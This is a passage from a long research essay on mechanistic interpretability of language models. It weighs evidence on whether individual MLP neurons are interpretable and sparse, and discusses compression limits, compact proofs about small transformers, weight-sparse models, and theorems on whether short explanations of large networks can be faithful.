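As with image classifiers, the natural comparison for neurons is with random directions, which are random mixtures of neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but the 2.9%, 95% and 73% figures describe only neurons. Without matching figures for random directions, those figures show that neurons are usable, but not that they are better than the alternatives.

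We can work out part of the comparison for sparsity. A random rotation turns a layer's 4,096 activations, whatever they are, into numbers that look like draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The largest 7.8% of such numbers account for only about 38% of the sum of the squares. Keeping only those would discard the other 62%, which would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9%. The experiment therefore suggests that neurons are much sparser than a random basis, though some other basis could be sparser still.

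Earlier work by Bills and colleagues scored descriptions of directions in one layer of a GPT-2 model. The average score was low for both neurons (0.147) and random directions (0.061). When the researchers adjusted directions step by step to make them easier to explain, the average rose to 0.718, so neurons were far from the easiest directions to explain, at least in that model.

Arora and colleagues also provide indirect evidence. No nonlinearity is applied along the axes of an MLP's output, so they are closer to an arbitrary basis, and circuits built on them were about 100 times larger than circuits built on neurons. But the output has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so this comparison is less clean than one between the neurons and a rotation of their activations.

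Another baseline is an untrained network, which Heap and colleagues recommend for SAEs. Descriptions of neurons need it too, since a random network's neurons might also respond to recognisable words just because its input is words. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and restored its effect from a description. This test partly addresses the problem, because switching off a neuron that the model doesn't use would cause no damage to repair.

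### How many jobs does a neuron have?

In Llama and Qwen, a neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u, where the MLP computes both g and u from the residual stream. g acts as a gate. When g is large and positive, the gate is open, and the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on u. Each neuron therefore has a positive and a negative pole, which may respond to different things.

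Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimated in October 2026 that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata describes these preliminary figures as a broad pointer that shouldn't be taken as precise.

Treating the poles separately doesn't make the decomposition less faithful, but it does change how jobs are counted. A neuron whose poles each have one job has two jobs by the older way of counting. If those jobs are unrelated, earlier researchers would have called the neuron polysemantic.

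Cammarata thinks that much apparent polysemanticity comes from the way neurons grow during training. A neuron that detects the letters "iy" may grow to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think it responded to unrelated things, though each step was a reasonable extension of the last. If this is the usual pattern, what a neuron responds to can be hard to guess but not arbitrary. Under superposition, by contrast, knowing one thing a neuron responds to would tell us almost nothing about the others.

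Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic instead studied which concepts a neuron's output adds to the residual stream. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

One example shows how a neuron can seem confusing when judged by its inputs but clear when judged by its output. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on prompts about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. From these prompts alone, it might seem to respond to computer security and theology, but in both cases it adds "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't include the name.

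The 1% and the 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata counts poles and checks how many jobs each has across all the text that strongly activates it, while Shone and Dunlap count individual cases and check whether a neuron is doing two unrelated things at that moment. A neuron could do one job in legal documents and an unrelated one in recipes without ever doing both at once. It would be polysemantic by Cammarata's measure but not by Shone and Dunlap's.

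Shone and Dunlap also confirmed an old complaint about neurons, that a single fact is spread across many of them, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap argue that facts are spread out but still readable. Even if they are right, anyone who wants the whole account of a fact still has to examine many neurons.

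### Objections

Whether a neuron has one job depends on what we count as one thing. For example, a neuron in Inception v1 responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. He may well be right, but people can find something in common between almost any two inputs if they try hard enough. We can test such a description on new cases. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should also respond to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. An explanation invented after the fact would probably fail that test.

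The answer also depends on how weak an activation we count. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that activates strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Its job is narrow if we count only the strongest activations, but becomes vaguer as we include weaker ones. Cammarata thinks the weaker activations are usually related to the main job, so lowering the threshold broadens the job more often than it makes the neuron unintelligible. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples of neurons and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

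Weak activations also caused the neurons' very low stability score in the work of Hu and colleagues, who counted nearly every neuron as active. So researchers who agree about the activations can still differ on whether to call the neurons dense or sparse.

The sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the larger models have many more neurons in total.

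| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

None of these models has experts, and even the smallest share here is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference is that their count left out the shared expert, which stayed switched on during the test. Including it raises the share to about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together instead of layer by layer, the model needed 12%.

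A person could not read 286,000 neurons for every token. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 because they were explaining one choice between two words, whereas the loss depends on everything the model predicts. Neurons are therefore sparse enough to explain particular behaviours but not to give a readable account of the whole computation, even if each one is perfectly clear. We might also expect a larger model to use more neurons at a time, because it knows more.

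Another complaint is that the neurons in an expert look very selective partly because they only receive the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. The model that Tigges and colleagues used may be different, since its routing depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai had not yet run the check on it.

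The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that interpretability is partly meant to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Averages over ordinary text don't help much with this. If a neuron has a rare mode that appears once in a million passages, omitting it from the description will hardly change the accuracy or the loss, but that mode could be the one involved in the harmful behaviour. Weak activations pose the same problem, because the 92.2% that seem dispensable on average might be important on a few unusual inputs.

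*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives early evidence on how much neurons help with safety. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, with no further training. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered model behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The detection results resemble those in MIB, where directions trained for a particular purpose beat general-purpose components.

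The same summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting includes three skeptical reactions to Cammarata's essay from other researchers, all from before Tigges and colleagues published their experiments. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If a model stores important information in patterns across many neurons, describing each neuron clearly won't be enough to explain the model.

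### Neurons or residual-stream coordinates?

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "neuron" for different things. The table sorts the main studies by what they tested.

| Study | Components tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | MLP neurons | SAE features are easier to describe |
| Mueller and colleagues | Residual-stream coordinates | SAE features are no better than coordinates, and trained directions beat both |
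| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons, MLP outputs and residual-stream coordinates | Neurons match SAE features, and MLP outputs need far larger circuits |
| Tigges and colleagues | MLP neurons | Strong activations carry most of the effect, and short descriptions predict them |
| Cammarata | MLP neurons | About 90% of poles have one main job |
| Shone and Dunlap | MLP neurons | Neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once |

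This distinction explains most of the disagreement about circuits. Researchers thought that neurons needed much larger circuits than SAE features largely because they had tested the coordinates of the MLP's output, and the gap mostly closed when Arora and colleagues used the hidden units. MIB shows that SAE features can fail to beat a basis that the architecture barely favours, but because of the same distinction, it shouldn't count as evidence for neurons.

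But the choice of component can't explain why Templeton and colleagues and the Goodfire researchers reached such different conclusions, because both tested MLP neurons; their methods differed more. Templeton and colleagues scored each neuron as a single unit and looked at the contexts in which it fired. The newer studies concentrate on strong activations, treat positive and negative activations separately, or examine a neuron's effect on the output, and they use much better language models to write the descriptions. They also study different models. Any of these differences could make neurons look clearer, and no comparison so far has varied them one at a time. It would help to apply the new methods to SAE features and random directions too, in the same model and at the same loss, since better tools may have raised the scores of every decomposition.

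## Whether a simpler description must be less faithful: coding limits and proofs about small transformers

Most of the methods so far gave up some faithfulness to get a simpler description. Even the neurons become an approximation once we drop their weak activations. The idea that a simpler description must always be less faithful, which these examples suggest, combines three claims with very different support. The first, that fewer bits allow less accuracy for given data, is a theorem. The second, that present methods usually lose accuracy when they simplify, is a measurement. The third, that any explanation of a large network short enough for a person to understand must be inaccurate, is only a conjecture.

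### The fewest bits for a given error

The theorem belongs to rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded. The rate is the number of bits in a message, and the distortion is the average error that remains after the receiver decodes it. The rate-distortion function, which Mencattini and colleagues apply to SAEs, is

R(D) = the smallest I(x; x̂) for which the average error is at most D,

where I(x; x̂), the mutual information, is the number of bits that the reconstruction x̂ carries about x. No code can keep the average error within D using fewer than R(D) bits per activation, though codes that combine many activations into one long message can come as close to R(D) as we like. Allowing more error never raises R(D), because every code that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one.

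For a single number drawn from a bell curve with variance σ², the function is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits,

as long as the squared error D is below σ². Reducing the error to a quarter of the variance takes one bit, and each further bit divides it by four again.

R(D) describes only the best possible code, and a particular description may use more bits than it needs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) calls the excess "redundancy". Removing redundancy does not reduce accuracy.

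The same paper considers representations judged by how well they support a task instead of how well they reproduce the input. Suppose the input is the roll of a die and the task is to report whether it is even. Encoding the roll takes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, but one bit is enough for a perfect answer, and accuracy falls only with less than one bit. Similarly, if a network's activations contain information that its later layers never use, we can drop that information without changing the network's behaviour. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also treats the training of language models as lossy compression, so training may already have removed some of the information that a model doesn't need.

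### Where GPT-2's saving comes from

Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's activations at one layer take 5,376 bits per token as raw coordinates but 1,405 when encoded with an SAE. The SAE explains only 93% of the variance. We can find out how much of the saving comes from tolerating that error by calculating how many bits an ideal code would need at the same error without using sparse features.

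Encoding with an error of 7% of the variance takes ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits per number, or about 1,473 bits for 768 numbers. An ideal code never needs more than this, because the bell curve is the hardest distribution to compress for a given variance and squared error. It needs fewer bits if some directions vary more than others. For example, suppose two directions have variances of 9 and 1, and we allow a total error of 2. Giving each direction an error of 20% of its own variance takes 2.32 bits. Giving each an error of 1 takes only ½ log₂ 9 = 1.58 bits, because the second direction needs no bits.

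| Description | Variance kept | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates at 7 bits each | nearly all | 5,376 |
| Each coordinate rounded separately, with short labels for common values | 93% | about 1,670 |
| Ideal code that makes no use of sparse features | 93% | at most 1,473 |
| SAE | 93% | at most 1,405 |

So tolerating the error could by itself provide nearly all of the saving. This is only an illustration. It doesn't show whether the SAE beats a generic code, because the ideal code reaches its limit only by coding very many activations together, and the SAE's figure is a crude upper bound that a better code would reduce. The second row shows that a practical method comes fairly close to the ideal if the coordinates roughly follow bell curves.

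The SAE's main advantage may therefore be that people can read its entries one at a time, which they couldn't do with an ideal code because each of its bits depends on many activations at once.

### When the shorter description is also exact

A simpler description can be just as accurate if the activations have the right structure. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons, and every list of activations is exactly the sum of 10 directions from a fixed set of 25,000. At 21.6 bits per active entry, a dictionary of those directions describes each list in 216 bits, while listing every neuron's activation takes 5,376. The reconstruction is exact apart from rounding, and the dictionary itself adds very little per token if the dataset is large. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these activations are far from a bell curve and their R(D) is much lower than a bell curve's.

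This can happen in practice, at least in toy networks, where Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the true columns almost exactly. Nobody knows whether the activations of real language models are exact sums of a few directions. If they are only approximately such sums, a sparse dictionary will leave an error that takes extra bits to encode.

A short code can also mix concepts, as in the earlier example of two concepts that usually occur together. Mencattini and colleagues define R*(D, P) as the lowest rate at which an SAE can keep its error within D and its polysemanticity within P. Tightening the limit P can never lower this rate, because it only excludes SAEs. For some data the rate may not rise either, but in their simulation with 20 concepts in six dimensions, requiring purer entries worsened the trade-off between sparsity and error.

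### Proofs about small transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured a related trade-off in networks small enough to check completely in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

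The networks solve the task simply, with an attention head that attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

The researchers used this understanding to prove that the networks have at least a certain accuracy. Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. A proof's length is roughly the amount of arithmetic in the calculation, and its quality is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

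The proofs at both extremes are trivial. Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) gives the exact accuracy but, much like the identity decomposition, requires no understanding of the network. An empty proof guarantees only that the accuracy is at least zero. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, including the following.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
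|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the full interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because, in these networks, correct answers on certain simpler inputs guarantee correct answers on the rest. It cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third cuts the work by only another factor of 16 but loses 25 points.

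The last two rows show that better understanding can improve a proof without making it noticeably longer. Consider the sum of y and −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the smallest value of each term gives 0 − 10 = −10. We avoid this error by combining the terms that depend on y before finding the smallest value. The trick in the table does this for two parts of the network and doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

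Understanding also has to be faithful. Some proofs treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number. Gross and colleagues found that, at the same proof length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks where this was closer to the truth. The relationship was loose, explaining only 41% of the variation even in the group of proofs with the clearest trend.

The short proofs lose accuracy because they must allow for the worst case in everything they leave out. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks.

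This trade-off is between the length of a proof and what it can guarantee, and it may exaggerate how much faithfulness an explanation loses when simplified. For example, the networks barely use the order of the numbers. Removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on order left the average accuracy essentially unchanged, at 99.93%. An explanation can therefore leave that part out with no measurable loss of accuracy, although a proof still has to show that the part does no harm. The results also depend on the 102 strategies the researchers devised, and shorter proofs with better guarantees may exist.

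*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the approach as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, no matter who found it. But nobody has yet shown that the approach can give useful guarantees for a large language model.

### Better trade-offs and what they count

Some of the accuracy that present methods lose comes from the form of their components. A transcoder with 32 active entries builds an MLP's output from 32 fixed directions, even if the output has 768 dimensions. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replaced these directions with larger components called experts. Their layer, the Mixture of Decoders, computes

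(Cᵀa) ∗ (Dᵀz),

where ∗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list z contains the layer's hidden units, most of which are active, and the matrix D converts them into an output. The list a has only a few nonzero entries, which select the active experts, and each expert has its own row of C with one scaling factor for every coordinate of the output.

The researchers trained 108 sparse layers of various kinds in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, replacing an MLP with a Mixture of Decoders raised the model's loss less than replacing it with a transcoder of the same size. The Mixture of Decoders had reconstruction errors up to ten times smaller. Its individual experts were about as useful as transcoder entries for recognising topics and steering the model's text.

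This improves the trade-off between loss and the number of active components, but an expert contains far more than a transcoder entry. To understand what an expert adds to the output, we also need to know the dense list that it rescales. Sending the layer's output in this form would require sending the 768 numbers in Dᵀz as well as the active experts, which would take longer than sending the output itself.

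The identity decomposition is also hard to exclude here. If one expert were always active and left every coordinate unscaled, the layer could copy the original MLP exactly and still count as having one active component. Oldfield and colleagues report that their layers learn a shared expert that performs a common transformation. The other experts specialise, so the layers haven't learned this trivial solution, but the number of active experts is a poor measure of how simple the description is.

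Other methods have improved without changing what an active component contains. Hu and colleagues' SAE, for example, raised both fidelity and stability. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) retrained an SAE for GPT-2 to limit its error on both ordinary sentences and nearby activations, such as those that synonyms might produce. The largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90%, and the average number of active entries fell by 81% to 13.9. By this measure, the original SAE was far from the best possible trade-off between error and sparsity.

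However, a small worst-case error doesn't guarantee a better average reconstruction. The list of active entries also remained unstable, with only two or three of the 20 strongest certain to stay among the strongest when the researchers allowed for synonyms. The instability may not come from the SAE, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences in which they replaced one word with a synonym.

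The trade-off also depends on which information we want to keep. Two equally sparse SAEs can have the same reconstruction error when one loses part of the first coordinate and the other loses an equal part of the second, but only the second SAE suits someone who needs the first coordinate. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra penalty for changing what simple linear models could predict from the activations. This kind of distortion fell by about 11%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But the new SAEs did worse at deciding whether Mary or John receives the drink, so preserving more information for new linear models didn't preserve all of GPT-2's own behaviour.

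### Training a simpler model instead

Researchers can train a network that is easier to describe, rather than simplify the description of an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

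They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside it fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The quotation mark circuit has 9 connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, another records which kind of quotation mark opened it, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

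Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a good score on the task used to find the circuit.

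These circuits consist of the model's own neurons and weights, so they need no approximate dictionary. However, making a model of fixed size sparser raises its loss, even though it improves the circuits. A larger model can do better on both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making the circuits harder to interpret.

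A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights make sense individually, which is not true in an ordinary model. This supports the claim that the sparse models are simpler, but it doesn't explain the models people use. To study those, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with small networks that translate between their activations. In early tests on two tasks, changing a feature in the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's predictions in the expected direction, though less strongly on one task. The translation is only approximate, so an explanation of the sparse model may not be faithful to the ordinary one.

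### Do large networks have short, accurate explanations?

Nobody has proved that a human-sized explanation of a large network must be inaccurate. The closest formal results use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's short program would also compute the model, so the model would be equally simple.

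This nearly restates the definition. The explanation might be wrong on only one input in a trillion, and a model with billions of weights might still have a short program. Rao also argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, take the model's performance into account. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the right output y for an input x, and let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Apart from small terms, they prove that on average

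−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x).

The first term is small when the model performs well. The proof treats the explanation as part of a program. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities, and then needs only about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits to pick out y. The explanation and those extra bits together make a program for y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. If the shortest program for the right output is 1,000 bits long, and the model's probabilities leave only 100 bits to specify, the explanation must contain at least about 900 bits.

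Suzuki and Wang conclude that a good model in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful, so regulators should assume that explanations will be incomplete. But their theorem covers only explanations that reproduce the model's probabilities to any desired precision, and Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work. The bound is also weak for a single short answer, because a program can contain the answer's text. C(y|x) is therefore at most about the length of the answer, and the explanation never has to be longer than that.

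The bound becomes much stronger when one explanation has to cover many questions. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a billion yes-or-no questions, and the answers follow no pattern. Reproducing them all takes a billion bits. By rate-distortion theory, even an approximate explanation that gets 90% of the answers right takes at least 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits per question. That makes 531 million bits, or about 66 megabytes, far more than a person could learn. Language models store a great many arbitrary facts, so I think this is the best argument for the conjecture.

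One reply is that we can understand how a model stores and retrieves facts without listing them, just as we can understand a database without reading every record. Such an explanation could be short and correct, but it wouldn't predict the model's individual answers. Whether it counts as faithful therefore depends on whether we require it to reproduce the model's output or only to describe the mechanism.

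Gauderis and colleagues rely on a more optimistic conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system with a suitable kind of knowledge. The reasoning is that a model succeeds by exploiting regularities in its task, and people often have concepts for the same regularities. A compressed description that keeps only the important behaviour should then consist of mechanisms that people can understand. The conjecture is compatible with both theorems because it doesn't require complete faithfulness. But it is still an assumption, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the idea that networks have human-understandable mechanisms as a belief that guides the field.

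*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) takes the opposite view. It compares language models with expert systems, which are programs that follow rules written by people. It argues, roughly, that if we could fully explain a capability, we could write it as rules and run it as an expert system, and that language models are valuable because they do what expert systems could not. But people failed to write those rules before they had a working model to study, and they might still extract them from one.

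Researchers' experience gives the pessimists some support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while behaviour over many tokens remains hard to summarise. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. But these difficulties could reflect the limits of present methods, so they don't show that short explanations are impossible.

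Much of the disagreement is about which behaviour is important enough to keep. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts that matter for an application, and even the pessimistic paper on unexplainable capabilities describes narrowing the most dangerous blind spots as valuable. But rare harmful behaviour, like a neuron's rare modes, hardly affects the average error. Researchers would have to decide in advance to give it extra weight, and they may not know what to look for.

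AI systems could help by reading explanations that are too long for people, as Gao and colleagues suggest for the large circuits they expect in more capable models. Explanations could then be longer, but people would depend on the AI's summary, another short description that might leave out something important.
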